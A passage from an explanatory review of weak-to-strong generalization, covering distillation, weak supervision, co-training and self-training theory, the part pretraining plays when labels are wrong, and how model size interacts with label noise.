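Smaller experiments in the paper make it possible to separate the effect of the student's larger size from that of its teacher. A teacher with 77.3% accuracy trained a student one size larger, which reached 79.5%. The larger network reached 79.2% when trained on the correct labels alone, so 1.9 points of the student's 2.2-point gain over its teacher would have come without any teacher. In a second pair, the student gained 2.0 points over its teacher, of which 1.7 would have come without one.

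When Xie and colleagues withheld the correct labels, students lost their advantage over their teachers. A student the same size as the 77.3% teacher reached 72.6% on teacher-labelled images, and three larger networks lost 4.1 to 5.2 points when trained the same way. The researchers attribute the drop to the new images, which came from a different source and often showed things outside ImageNet's classes. The headline result therefore depended on the correct labels, but the change of images means this was not a clean test of teacher labels.

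The "noise" in the method's name refers to distorting the student's training images and randomly switching off parts of its network. The teacher labelled the clean images using its whole network. In one comparison, the teacher's accuracy was 84.0%, while a student trained on the teacher-labelled images reached 84.3% without noise and 85.1% with it. Because of the distortion, the student had to give the same answer to many versions of one picture, and this requirement became central to the later theory.

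### Learning from a very poor teacher

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, used a much worse teacher. They stopped its training after one pass through CIFAR-100, when it classified 15.48% of test images correctly. A student that reached 68.38% accuracy without a teacher reached 70.65% with this one.

The student's training objective explains how this can happen. In its simplest form, the target for each image is a mixture:

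target = (1 − α) × correct label + α × teacher's probabilities

If α is below one half, the correct class always has the largest share of the student's target, so even a teacher that is certain of a wrong class only makes the correct label less certain. Yuan and colleagues point out that if the teacher gives every class the same probability, the formula is the same as label smoothing, an established way to keep networks from becoming overconfident. Such a teacher would be right on 1% of images in a 100-class task but could still help the student.

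This student beat its teacher by 55 points, the largest margin among the precedents. The result is also the least relevant to the 2023 finding, because the student learned the task from correct labels, which the teacher only softened.

*BAM! Born-Again Multi-Task Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) raises the concern that the teacher's performance may limit a student that learns only by imitation. Its method therefore gradually shifts the student's training from the teacher's outputs to the correct labels.

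### Classifiers trained on hand-written rules

The closest precedent, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), uses short rules written by users instead of a teacher network. It is for people with plenty of data but few labels. Each rule labels some examples and abstains on the rest. For instance, a rule might look for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. Snorkel estimates each rule's reliability from how often the rules agree, combines their votes into soft labels, and trains a classifier on those labels.

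The researchers compared the combined rules with the classifier on four tasks that involve finding facts in text. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of reported facts that are right) with recall (the share of true facts found).

| Task | Combined rules | Classifier trained on the rules' labels | Classifier trained on hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in research abstracts | 33.8 | 54.1 | not available |
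| Pain levels in medical notes | 74.9 | 81.4 | not available |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 38.5 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in news articles | 57.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

In three of the four tasks, the classifier beat the rules that had labelled its data. On the chemicals and diseases task, the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 0.77. On the married couples task, the classifier did worse than the rules, but so did the classifier trained on hand labels, so there was no gap to recover.

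These students trained without correct labels, although the researchers used a small labelled set to choose training settings. The rules are fixed functions of the text, so they repeat the same errors on the same text. The main difference from OpenAI's 2023 experiment is that the rules can abstain, whereas its weak supervisors label every example. Much of the students' gain came from finding facts on which the rules had abstained. On chemicals and diseases, recall rose from 30.4% to 54.3% while precision fell from 52.3% to 38.8%. On chemical reactions, precision rose as well, from 78.6% to 87.0%.

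The next table sets the four precedents against the conditions that matter most here.

| Experiment | Errors in the student's labels | Teacher compared with student | Correct labels in the student's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furlanello and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | almost none in the main tests | equal, or up to 12 points weaker | in effect, through the teacher |
| Xie and colleagues | the teacher's errors on new images | 0.5 points weaker in the main test | yes |
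| Yuan and colleagues | very many in the teacher's part of the target | up to 55 points weaker | yes |
| Ratner and colleagues | the rules' errors, plus abstentions | weaker on three of four tasks | no, except to choose settings |

Pretraining played little part in these results, although Ratner and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet for another task, detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays. The rules labeled each X-ray using the radiologist's written report, while the classifier received only the image, so it couldn't copy a rule by spotting the word that triggers it. The classifier scored 72.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance, compared with 76.2 for a classifier trained on hand labels.

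### How fixed errors can be outvoted

Suppose a supervisor labels 100 near-identical inputs that all belong to class A. It labels 70 of them A and 30 B, and would make the same 30 mistakes if asked again. The student cannot tell these inputs apart and must give them all the same answer. Answering A contradicts 30 labels and answering B contradicts 70, so training on the weak labels leads the student to answer A, which is correct for all 100 inputs.

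If the supervisor wrongly labels all 100 inputs in a group as B, the student can match every label by answering B and be wrong on all 100. If only 60 of the labels are wrong, the student can do worse than its supervisor by answering B for every input, including the 40 that the supervisor labeled correctly.

Suppose a dataset has ten groups of 100 inputs, and the supervisor labels 70 inputs correctly in each of nine groups and none in the tenth. If the student labels every input in the nine groups correctly but copies the supervisor's errors in the tenth, it is right on 900 of the 1,000 inputs, while the supervisor is right on 630. They agree on 730 inputs, the 630 that the supervisor labels correctly and the 100 errors that the student copies. Their agreement is therefore higher than the supervisor's accuracy, as it was in the 2023 experiments.

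Two earlier theories set out, in different ways, when the errors fall so that the student comes out ahead.

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to classify university web pages with few labelled examples. Each page can be described by the words on it or by the words in links that point to it. They assumed that either description is enough to identify the class, and that the two are independent once the class is known. They proved that, under these assumptions, unlabelled pages can raise any weak initial predictor to arbitrarily high accuracy, as long as the task is learnable from labels with random errors.

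For example, suppose a rule based only on links is right on 70% of faculty pages and 70% of other pages. The wording of the links determines which pages it mislabels. But if a student is trained only on the text of the pages, each label has the same 70% chance of being right, whatever the words on the page. The errors therefore act like random noise for this student, and they cancel out with enough pages. The X-ray classifier had a similar advantage, although a report and its image are unlikely to be fully independent.

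Blum and Mitchell first call independence a somewhat plausible starting point, then remark that their theorem suggests it is "not really so plausible after all", because unlabelled data alone would then almost determine the classes. If the two descriptions are instead always identical, the second may add nothing. In the 2023 experiments, supervisor and student read the same text, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

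Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, replaced the two descriptions with neighbourhoods. In their analysis, two inputs are neighbours if small changes, such as the distortions used for Noisy Student, can turn them into the same input. They make three assumptions:

- **Expansion:** within a class, any sufficiently small set of inputs has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as large as the set, where *c* is greater than 1.
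- **Separation:** neighbours rarely belong to different classes.
- **Consistency:** training penalises the student for giving different answers to an input and its altered versions.

If *c* is 4 and the teacher mislabels 10% of a class, the neighbourhood of those inputs covers at least 40% of the class. Correctly labelled neighbours therefore make up at least 30% of the class, three times the mislabelled share. A consistent student that reproduced the errors would fit the teacher's labels worse overall than one that corrected them. These neighbours correspond to the 70 correct labels in the worked example.

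Expansion is a property of all possible inputs, not of the training set, whose examples usually lie too far apart to be neighbours. To test whether the assumption is realistic, Wei and colleagues searched the full range of pictures that an image-generating network could produce. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours that were much closer than any picture in a sample of 100,000.

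They set out to explain why self-training "often improves over the pseudolabeler, despite no access to true labels". The pseudolabeler is the teacher, so they were describing the central 2023 finding three years earlier, though without the large difference in capability between teacher and student.

### Why noisy-label theory falls short

Lang and colleagues adapted this approach to weak supervision in 2024. They object to treating a model's fixed errors as noise, and they argue that most existing theory leaves out the student model.

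Even theories written specifically for rule-based labels don't explain how a student can become more accurate than its teacher. Lang and colleagues apply one earlier error bound to a balanced two-class task. If a share α of the weak labels is wrong, the bound guarantees only that the student's error on the labelled inputs is at most 4α(1 − α). With 20% of labels wrong, that allows the student an error of 64%. The bound is valid but can't distinguish a student that corrects its teacher from one that copies it. Another theory assumes that an input provides no information about the true class beyond what the weak label already contains, which would make training a student pointless.

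They therefore separate correction, where the student is more accurate than its supervisor on inputs the supervisor labelled, from coverage, where the student does well on inputs the supervisor skipped, as the Snorkel classifiers did. Their theorems assume less about the student than those of Wei and colleagues. The student only has to give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours, rather than be consistent across every neighbour of nearly every input. Blum and Mitchell's setting is a special case of the coverage theorem.

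Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews. The supervisor labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise abstained. A student that saw only word counts could reproduce this rule perfectly by giving weight to only those two words, so its training objective would not favor any improvement on the rule. Lang and colleagues instead used a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model, which gives similar representations to reviews with similar meanings.

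On negative reviews that the rule had labelled, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%, taking the worst of five runs. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. The researchers estimated expansion by paraphrasing reviews so that the rule's answer changed, and found more expansion for the negative reviews. From these estimates, the theorem bounded the student's error at 5% on negative reviews and 37% on positive ones, so it predicted an improvement only on the negative reviews. A student can therefore be more accurate than its supervisor on one part of a task and not on another, and the structure of the data helps to predict where it will improve.

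### The gain as a projection

For tasks with numerical answers, Charikar and colleagues showed that the student's average squared error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two models. This bound holds for any function used as the teacher.

In a small example, four inputs each have a true value of 10. The teacher predicts 8, 10, 12 and 14, and the student must give every input the same number. The student's best fit to the teacher's predictions is their average, 11.

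- The teacher's error is (4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 6.
- The disagreement is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5.
- The student's error is 1, which is exactly 6 − 5.

This is the numerical version of the example with 100 inputs that a student must treat alike. If the teacher had predicted 13 every time, the student would have done the same, and both would have had an error of 9.

The proof treats functions as points and the average squared difference between them as squared distance. The trained student is the point nearest the teacher within the convex set of functions available to the student, called the teacher's projection onto the set. Because the set is convex, a point a small step from the student towards the truth is also in the set, so it can't be closer to the teacher than the student is. The angle at the student between the directions to the truth and to the teacher must therefore be at least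 90 degrees. The side opposite this angle runs from the teacher to the truth, so its square is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which gives the inequality.

The assumption that the student can represent the truth matters. Suppose the true values are 8, 8, 14 and 14, and the teacher predicts 8, 9, 13 and 14. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.5. A student that must give one number for all four inputs predicts 11 and has a mean squared error of 9. It disagrees with its teacher a great deal only because it cannot represent the true values.

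In the relaxed version of the theorem, the error terms due to limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes sixteen times as much data. Charikar and colleagues also suggest choosing among several possible teachers by picking the one for which the teacher's error minus the disagreement between student and teacher is smallest. Estimating each teacher's true error requires some correct labels.

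### Whether the 2023 result was surprising

Burns and colleagues report that students consistently beat their supervisors, but remark that "it is not obvious why this should happen at all", especially with plain fine-tuning.

The remark is reasonable if it means that nothing guaranteed the result. Training rewards the student for copying its teacher's labels, and if the teacher mislabels every example in a group, the student can learn to copy that error completely. No theorem could therefore promise an improvement for every supervisor. Wei and colleagues' guarantee also relies on an explicit penalty for inconsistent answers, which plain fine-tuning doesn't have. Nobody had shown in advance that a small language model's errors would be scattered in a way that a large one corrects.

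The claim is less convincing as a description of what researchers understood in 2023. Wei and colleagues had already tried to explain why students can be more accurate than their teachers, and more than twenty years before them, Blum and Mitchell had shown how fixed errors can act as random noise for a different learner. The Snorkel classifiers, trained with a standard objective, had been more accurate than the rules that labeled their training data. Even the inequality of Charikar and colleagues, which came after the OpenAI paper, rests on a textbook property of projections.

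Part of the central finding was therefore already known. Students had outperformed weaker supervisors without training on correct labels, and theory explained how. But in the clearest cases, the supervisors were rules that left some inputs unlabeled, and part of the students' gain came from labeling those inputs. In earlier work with neural teachers, the student received correct labels, either directly or through a teacher that had fitted them. The 2023 experiments trained students without those labels, had the supervisor label every input, and found the effect across much larger gaps between teacher and student.

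### When self-training helps and when it hurts

If one round of training on a model's predictions removes errors, more rounds might remove more. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) worked out the exact effect of repeated rounds in linear regression with more features than examples. The first model trains on labels with random errors, and each later model trains only on fresh inputs labelled by the model before it. All the models have the same capacity.

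In each round, the error left over from the original noise shrinks, but the model also loses some of what it had learned about the task. The first effect is usually larger early on and the second later, so the total error falls and then rises.

To apply the formulas to an example, suppose there are twice as many features as examples and inputs vary 25 times as much in one direction as in any other. The true relationship lies entirely along that direction, with strength 1, and the noise in the original labels has variance 4.

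| Rounds of self-training | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (first model) | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.28 |
| 20 | 7.9 |

The first student has slightly more than half its teacher's error, and the error is lowest after three rounds. After twenty rounds, it is almost double the original teacher's. With unlimited rounds, it would approach 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

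The student improves on its teacher because it has fewer examples than features. Its data therefore show the teacher's behaviour in only some directions, and the fitting method sets the rest to zero. Noise is spread over all directions, so each round removes about half of it. The signal lies along the direction in which inputs vary most, and almost any sample reveals that direction well. With at least as many examples as features, the student reproduces its teacher exactly, which agrees with the argument by Burns and colleagues that a student with unlimited data would have a PGR of 0.

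Wu and colleagues connect the rising part of the curve to model collapse, the deterioration that other researchers have found in models trained repeatedly on generated data. They cite 2025 work by Garg and colleagues and by He and colleagues on mixing fresh real data into each round as a remedy. They also propose a way to use the data to choose the number of rounds.

In this model, the only errors come from random noise in the first set of labels, so the direction in which inputs vary most holds the signal. If a weak supervisor made a systematic error along that direction, the student would learn the error almost unchanged.

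## What pretraining adds when labels are weak

Unlike the students in born-again networks and Noisy Student, the 2023 students started as pretrained models, and Burns and colleagues base their explanation on this difference. They reason that a model that can write complicated code probably also represents whether code does what the user asked. Weak labels then only need to indicate that the task is to judge code, rather than teach the student how to judge it. Burns and colleagues call this eliciting an ability. They call a task "salient" to a model when the model's internal features already represent it clearly.

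If the student already gained the ability in pretraining, its supervisor's errors matter less. Labels that are right 70% of the time may be too inaccurate to learn a subject from, but still good enough to show the student which of several familiar tasks to do. Testing this explanation requires evidence that the student had the ability before it was trained on weak labels.

### Signs that the student already has the ability

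Prompting gives the most direct evidence because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave models of different sizes an instruction, either alone or with five correctly labelled examples. Most models did poorly, but with five examples the largest ones did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. Five examples can't convey much science or ethics, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

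The team then used the weak supervisor's labels in the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels and improved with better supervisors. For the largest students, this prompting matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, but fine-tuning with the added confidence loss was generally better. Smaller students also outperformed their supervisors after fine-tuning but did poorly with weakly labelled prompts, so the explanation fits the largest models best.

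Weak labels can also suppress an ability, as happened with some models on chess puzzles. The pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the models could attempt the puzzles without fine-tuning. Some large students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this, since it compares the student only with its supervisor and its ceiling.

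In reward modelling, where PGR was only about 10%, the researchers tried to make the task more salient. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and responses in the preference data, without the preference labels. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model given the same extra training. PGR also improved when the supervisors received this training. But some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the extra text could have taught the student something new as well as bringing out what it could already do.

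The last piece of evidence uses linear probes, the simple classifiers from the SciQ experiment. Burns and colleagues compared average accuracy on a subset of the language datasets:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 6 of the 10 points between the probe and full fine-tuning, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the model's features. This fits the elicitation account, but it also shows that the weak labels helped reshape the pretrained features. The 78% is not a weak-to-strong result, because the probe was trained on correct labels.

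The effect does not require reshaping, however. When the team froze both models and trained only probes, with the weak model's probe labeling the data for the strong model's probe, the results followed the same trends as full fine-tuning.

### The objection that the answers were in the pretraining data

Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the models' pretraining text included human answers to questions like those in SciQ. If so, a student might do well by recalling such answers, and the weak labels would only have to trigger the recall. A future model couldn't have learned superhuman abilities from human examples, so those abilities might be harder to bring out. The 2023 results could then be too optimistic. Burns and colleagues conjecture that this problem inflates the prompting results more than the fine-tuning results, but they didn't test this.

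They replied with an experiment on image models. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained a linear probe on each student's frozen features to predict those labels, then tested it on another 10,000 photographs. AlexNet itself was right on 56.6% of them.

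| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, although neither was pretrained on class labels. The better student gained more accuracy but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher.

The experiment answers the strongest form of the objection, that students can beat their supervisors only by recalling answers from pretraining. It is a small test, with one supervisor and two students, and it doesn't show how much recall contributed to the language results. The students also didn't need to have "known" the ImageNet classes in any strong sense. If DINO gives similar features to photographs of similar objects, a probe fitted to AlexNet's labels will tend to follow the majority label among similar images and so correct AlexNet's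 scattered errors, as in the earlier example of 100 near-identical inputs. Pretraining would then contribute a good measure of which images are alike.

### Earlier evidence that pretraining protects against wrong labels

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) wrote *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* in response to a finding that image models trained from scratch for long enough could match pretrained ones. They suspected that this held only for clean data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with randomly corrupted labels, at eleven levels of corruption from none to complete. They compared networks that started from random weights with networks pretrained on downsized, correctly labeled ImageNet photographs.

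The researchers summarised each set of eleven runs by the area under the curve of test error against corruption, where lower is better. Pretraining cut this area from 28.7% to 15.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.4% to 39.1% on CIFAR-100. It helped more than Forward correction, a method designed for noisy labels, which reached 25.5% and 52.6% without pretraining. Another method uses a small set of examples known to be correctly labelled. On CIFAR-10, it reached 7.2% with pretraining and 5% such examples, compared with 11.5% without pretraining and 10% such examples.

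Hendrycks and colleagues also checked for a form of leakage by removing 153 ImageNet classes related to those in CIFAR-10 and pretraining again. The error was 14.5%, slightly better than before, so the protection didn't depend on having already learned the target classes.

This work differs from the 2023 explanation in two ways. The label errors were random, so pretraining may only have reduced the amount of data needed to average them out. The pretrained networks also trained on the corrupted labels for 10 passes, at a low learning rate, while the others trained for 100. Long training on wrong labels leads to memorisation, so part of the benefit may have come from the shorter training that pretraining made possible.

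Pretraining without class labels also helped. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports large gains on corrupted labels when a network also learned to predict how far an image had been rotated, though it learned this during the main training, not before it. In *SCARF* (2021), adding label-free pretraining to one standard training method improved accuracy by an average of 2.6% when 30% of the training labels had been replaced at random, compared with 1.5% when the labels were clean.

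The closest earlier study of language models is Tänzer, Ruder and Rei's *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021). They fine-tuned BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in text after randomly permuting up to half of the training labels. Performance rose quickly, levelled off for several passes through the data, and fell only when BERT began to memorise the wrong labels. Before that drop, BERT did not reproduce the wrong labels even on the words it was training on, and 30% noise lowered validation performance by only 0.9%. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order in arithmetic, where models learn right answers before they memorise errors.

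A network with BERT's design but random starting weights had no such plateau and did worse overall, so Tänzer and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to pretraining. Other pretrained language models behaved like BERT, but a pretrained image network began to memorise wrong labels immediately, which suggests that the type of pretraining matters too.

The same study also found a drawback, which is that BERT needed about 25 examples of a rare class before it predicted that class at all, and about 100 to predict it with some accuracy. Pretraining had inclined it to follow frequent patterns and ignore isolated labels, whether those labels were wrong or merely rare. This helps when a supervisor's mistakes are isolated, but not when the supervisor makes the same mistake hundreds of times on the same kind of input. The earlier comparison of random errors with automatically labelled Hausa news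 suggests the same.

Work on misleading cues came closer to the probe result. A classifier might learn to recognise water birds by the water behind them. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that such a classifier can give badly biased answers while its features still represent the intended concept well, and that retraining the last layer is enough to correct the answers. Burns and colleagues, whose team included Izmailov, describe their own probe result as closely related. But the bias in their experiments comes from the weak supervisor's wrong labels, whereas a typical dataset with misleading cues has correct labels and a misleading selection of examples.

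Part of the 2023 explanation was therefore already known. Earlier researchers had shown that pretraining, with or without class labels, limits the damage from random label errors, and that good features can survive biased training. None of these studies used labels from a weaker model, as the AlexNet experiment did. Such labels contain errors that follow a pattern the student could learn. No earlier report of label-free pretraining combined with a weaker model's labels has been found.

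### What the teacher supplies and what pretraining supplies

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) makes the elicitation account precise enough to test its limits. It treats a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts, one of which is the right one for the task. Weak labels come from the right concept but contain errors. In one example, the task is to answer questions in the style of a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answered in the right style but named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, given other weak answers as examples in its prompt, picked up the pirate style from them but drew on its own pretraining to correctly name Paul Newman.

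Fine-tuning on the weak answers worked less well. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 could no longer list rhymes for "instruct". Somerstep and colleagues prove, for a linear version of the problem, that fine-tuning on a biased supervisor's labels leaves an error that more data can't remove. They recommend prompting the strong model to relabel the data, then training on the new labels. Their bound allows a student to beat its supervisor, so it is compatible with the 2023 results, but it implies that plain fine-tuning leaves some of the student's ability unused.

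Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, separate the two contributions more fully. They begin with linear regression in which the teacher and student each penalize large coefficients equally in every direction. The student can improve on the teacher by making up for a penalty that was too small, but it can never do better than a teacher whose penalty is already optimal.

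They then give the student a direction learned in pretraining, along which it pays almost no penalty. With very large datasets and models, the difference in error becomes:

student's error − teacher's error = Δ − ζ² × *B*

Δ is the difference without pretraining, *B* is never negative, and ζ measures how well the pretrained direction matches the true one, from 0 to 1. The benefit grows with the square of ζ, so a ζ of 0.5 gives a quarter of the maximum benefit and a ζ of 0.9 gives 81%. If ζ is high enough, the student can beat even an optimally tuned teacher. The student shrinks the teacher's answer in every direction except the pretrained one, which mostly reduces error if the pretrained direction is right.

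Their last model divides a task into an easy part and a hard part. Holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, for example, requires vocabulary and grammar, which are easy to learn but specific to that language, and logical reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful everywhere. A teacher without pretraining learns only the easy part from its data. The student already has the hard part from pretraining, and one training step on the teacher's labels adds the easy part. Too much training on those labels could make the student lose the hard part.

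This differs from the 2023 explanation because the teacher teaches the student something new. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student's internal weights come to reflect both parts of the task, which is weaker than proving that its final answers are more accurate than the teacher's. Still, the division seems more realistic than pure elicitation, and it fits the probe experiment, in which weak labels changed the student's features.

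A student can also gain when its teacher is perfectly capable of the task. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, study teachers whose errors come mainly from random noise in the labels they trained on. Each model relies on a limited number of feature directions for a task, called its intrinsic dimension. Dong and colleagues cite earlier findings that good pretraining tends to lower this number. For error due to noise, they show that:

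teacher's error is proportional to *d*<sub>w</sub>

student's error is proportional to *d*<sub>both</sub> + (*d*<sub>s</sub> / *N*) × (*d*<sub>w</sub> − *d*<sub>both</sub>)

Here *d*<sub>w</sub> and *d*<sub>s</sub> are the intrinsic dimensions of teacher and student, *d*<sub>both</sub> measures the overlap between their features, and *N* is the number of weak labels. The student inherits the teacher's noise where their features overlap. Where they don't, the noise is effectively random for the student and averages out as *N* grows, much as it does between Blum and Mitchell's two descriptions of a web page.

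Suppose the teacher has 200 dimensions, the student has 100, and there are 1,000 weak labels. With an overlap of 10, the student's error is 10 + 0.1 × 190 = 29, compared with 200 for the teacher. With an overlap of 90, the student's error is 101. In simulations that set the overlap directly, Dong and colleagues found that a smaller overlap led to a higher PGR. With little noise, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher. For systematic errors, their theorem gives only an upper limit on the student's error, so it doesn't explain how a student could correct a supervisor that can't do the task.

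Their evidence about overlap from real models is less convincing. In one experiment, five image networks taught the model CLIP to estimate people's ages from photographs, and PGR tended to be higher where the measured overlap was a smaller share of the teacher's dimensions. But because the models have different numbers of features, the researchers matched them up through a random matrix before measuring overlap. Two random sets of directions would overlap by the product of their dimensions divided by the size of the space. For CLIP and the teacher ResNet50, that is 443 × 522 / 768 = 301.1, and the reported overlap is 301.06. The same calculation, using the smaller of the two feature counts as the size of the space, reproduces the figures for the other four teachers to within 0.25. The measurements therefore reflect the sizes of the models and don't show whether their features are alike.

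## Whether larger models copy more of the errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisor's errors, and called this surprising. One might expect the opposite, because larger networks have more capacity and can fit more of the wrong labels in their training data. But it doesn't follow that they will give more of their supervisor's wrong answers on new inputs. Most earlier research on model size and wrong labels concerns only how many wrong labels a network can fit in training.

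### Fitting wrong labels in the training data

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten classes chosen at random, then trained standard image networks without changing the training settings. A network with 1.6 million parameters fitted all 50,000 random labels. On new images it was right 9.8% of the time, no better than chance. Another network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

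They also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can fit any labels on *n* examples that are each described by *d* numbers. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, and the network in the experiment had sixteen times as many. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result mattered to theorists. If networks generalised well because they could learn only simple functions, they would have failed to fit random labels.

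When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks had learned the signal that remained in the data and memorised the corrupted labels.

However, a random wrong label on one image doesn't indicate which wrong answer to give for another. A weak supervisor can label any input, so a student can copy its errors on inputs that neither model has trained on. Experiments with random labels can't measure that kind of copying.

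Larger networks do copy more errors on inputs very close to a mislabelled training example. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), small networks fitted mostly the correct labels and almost none of the wrong ones. The largest networks confidently predicted the wrong label at each mislabelled image and in the space immediately around it.

### When larger networks do worse

The effect of memorising wrong labels on test error depends on the network's size. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network is just large enough to fit all its training labels. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) summarises earlier research showing that label noise makes the pattern much stronger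 and raises the peak.

*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports double descent on 4,000 MNIST images when 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, more label noise raised the peak and moved it towards larger networks, because wrong labels take more capacity to fit.

*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) explains the peak by splitting test error into bias and variance. Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training samples, and it falls as networks grow. Variance is how much predictions change between training samples, and it rises and then falls as networks grow. Label noise increases the variance, and with enough noise the total error peaks too.

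Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, found that error can rise a second time at the largest network sizes, which they call the final ascent. This is an exception to double descent, which suggests that any network well past the peak in error should improve as it grows. Xue and colleagues credit Nakkiran and colleagues, among others, with showing that noise raises the peak, but argue that this work missed the second rise.

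Their theory uses a two-layer linear network in which training changes only the second layer and penalises large weights. The effect of noise depends on κ, the variance of the label noise divided by the number of examples per input dimension. Doubling the number of examples halves κ. For a moderate penalty (λ₀ = 0.5), the model gives the errors below, where 1 is the error of always predicting zero.

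| Width divided by input dimension | No noise | κ = 0.2 | κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Without noise, wider networks always do better. When κ is 1, the best width is less than twice the input dimension, and an extremely wide network does no better than one that always predicts zero. Wider networks can fit the noise with smaller weights, so the same penalty constrains them less.

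Experiments with real networks showed the same pattern, and the amount of data mattered a great deal. With 60% of labels wrong, the final ascent appeared when Xue and colleagues trained on 3,000 MNIST images but not on 30,000. On CIFAR-10 it appeared with 2,500 images but not with 10,000. Other conditions mattered too:

- **Regularisation:** on CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, doubling the penalty on large weights turned ordinary double descent into a final ascent.
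- **Type of error:** with 40% noise on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, errors that depended on the true class produced a final ascent, while uniformly random errors did not.
- **Training method:** ELR, a method designed to resist wrong labels, produced a final ascent with 40% random noise on the full dataset.

Regularisation protects against noise, but it helps networks of intermediate width most, so the widest ones look worse by comparison.

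These results show that wrong labels can harm larger networks more, but for a different reason than copying a supervisor. Xue and colleagues attribute the final ascent to variance, meaning that networks trained on different samples make different mistakes. Students that faithfully copied one supervisor would all make the same mistakes, which would show up as bias.

### Fitting every wrong label and still predicting well

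A model can fit every wrong label in its training data and still predict well on new data, which theorists call benign overfitting. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved that this can happen when the labels come from a weak teacher.

In their model, the teacher learns from *n* correct labels and then labels a larger set of examples for the student. The student is a linear classifier with far more features than training examples, so many sets of weights fit all the weak labels. Training picks the set with the smallest overall size. The student's features include all of the teacher's, so the student could represent the teacher exactly.

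A few of the features vary strongly and one of these determines the true class, while a vast number of others vary only slightly. To fit a wrong label, the student can put a tiny weight on each of many minor features that together happen to single out that training example. On a new example, these tiny contributions mostly cancel. The true signal stays in one place, and even labels that are barely better than guessing add up there if there are enough of them. The student's score on a new example and its accuracy are then:

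score = survival × true signal + contamination × random noise

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan(survival / contamination)

The student is right 75% of the time if survival and contamination are equal, 97% if survival is ten times contamination, and 53% if survival is a tenth of contamination.

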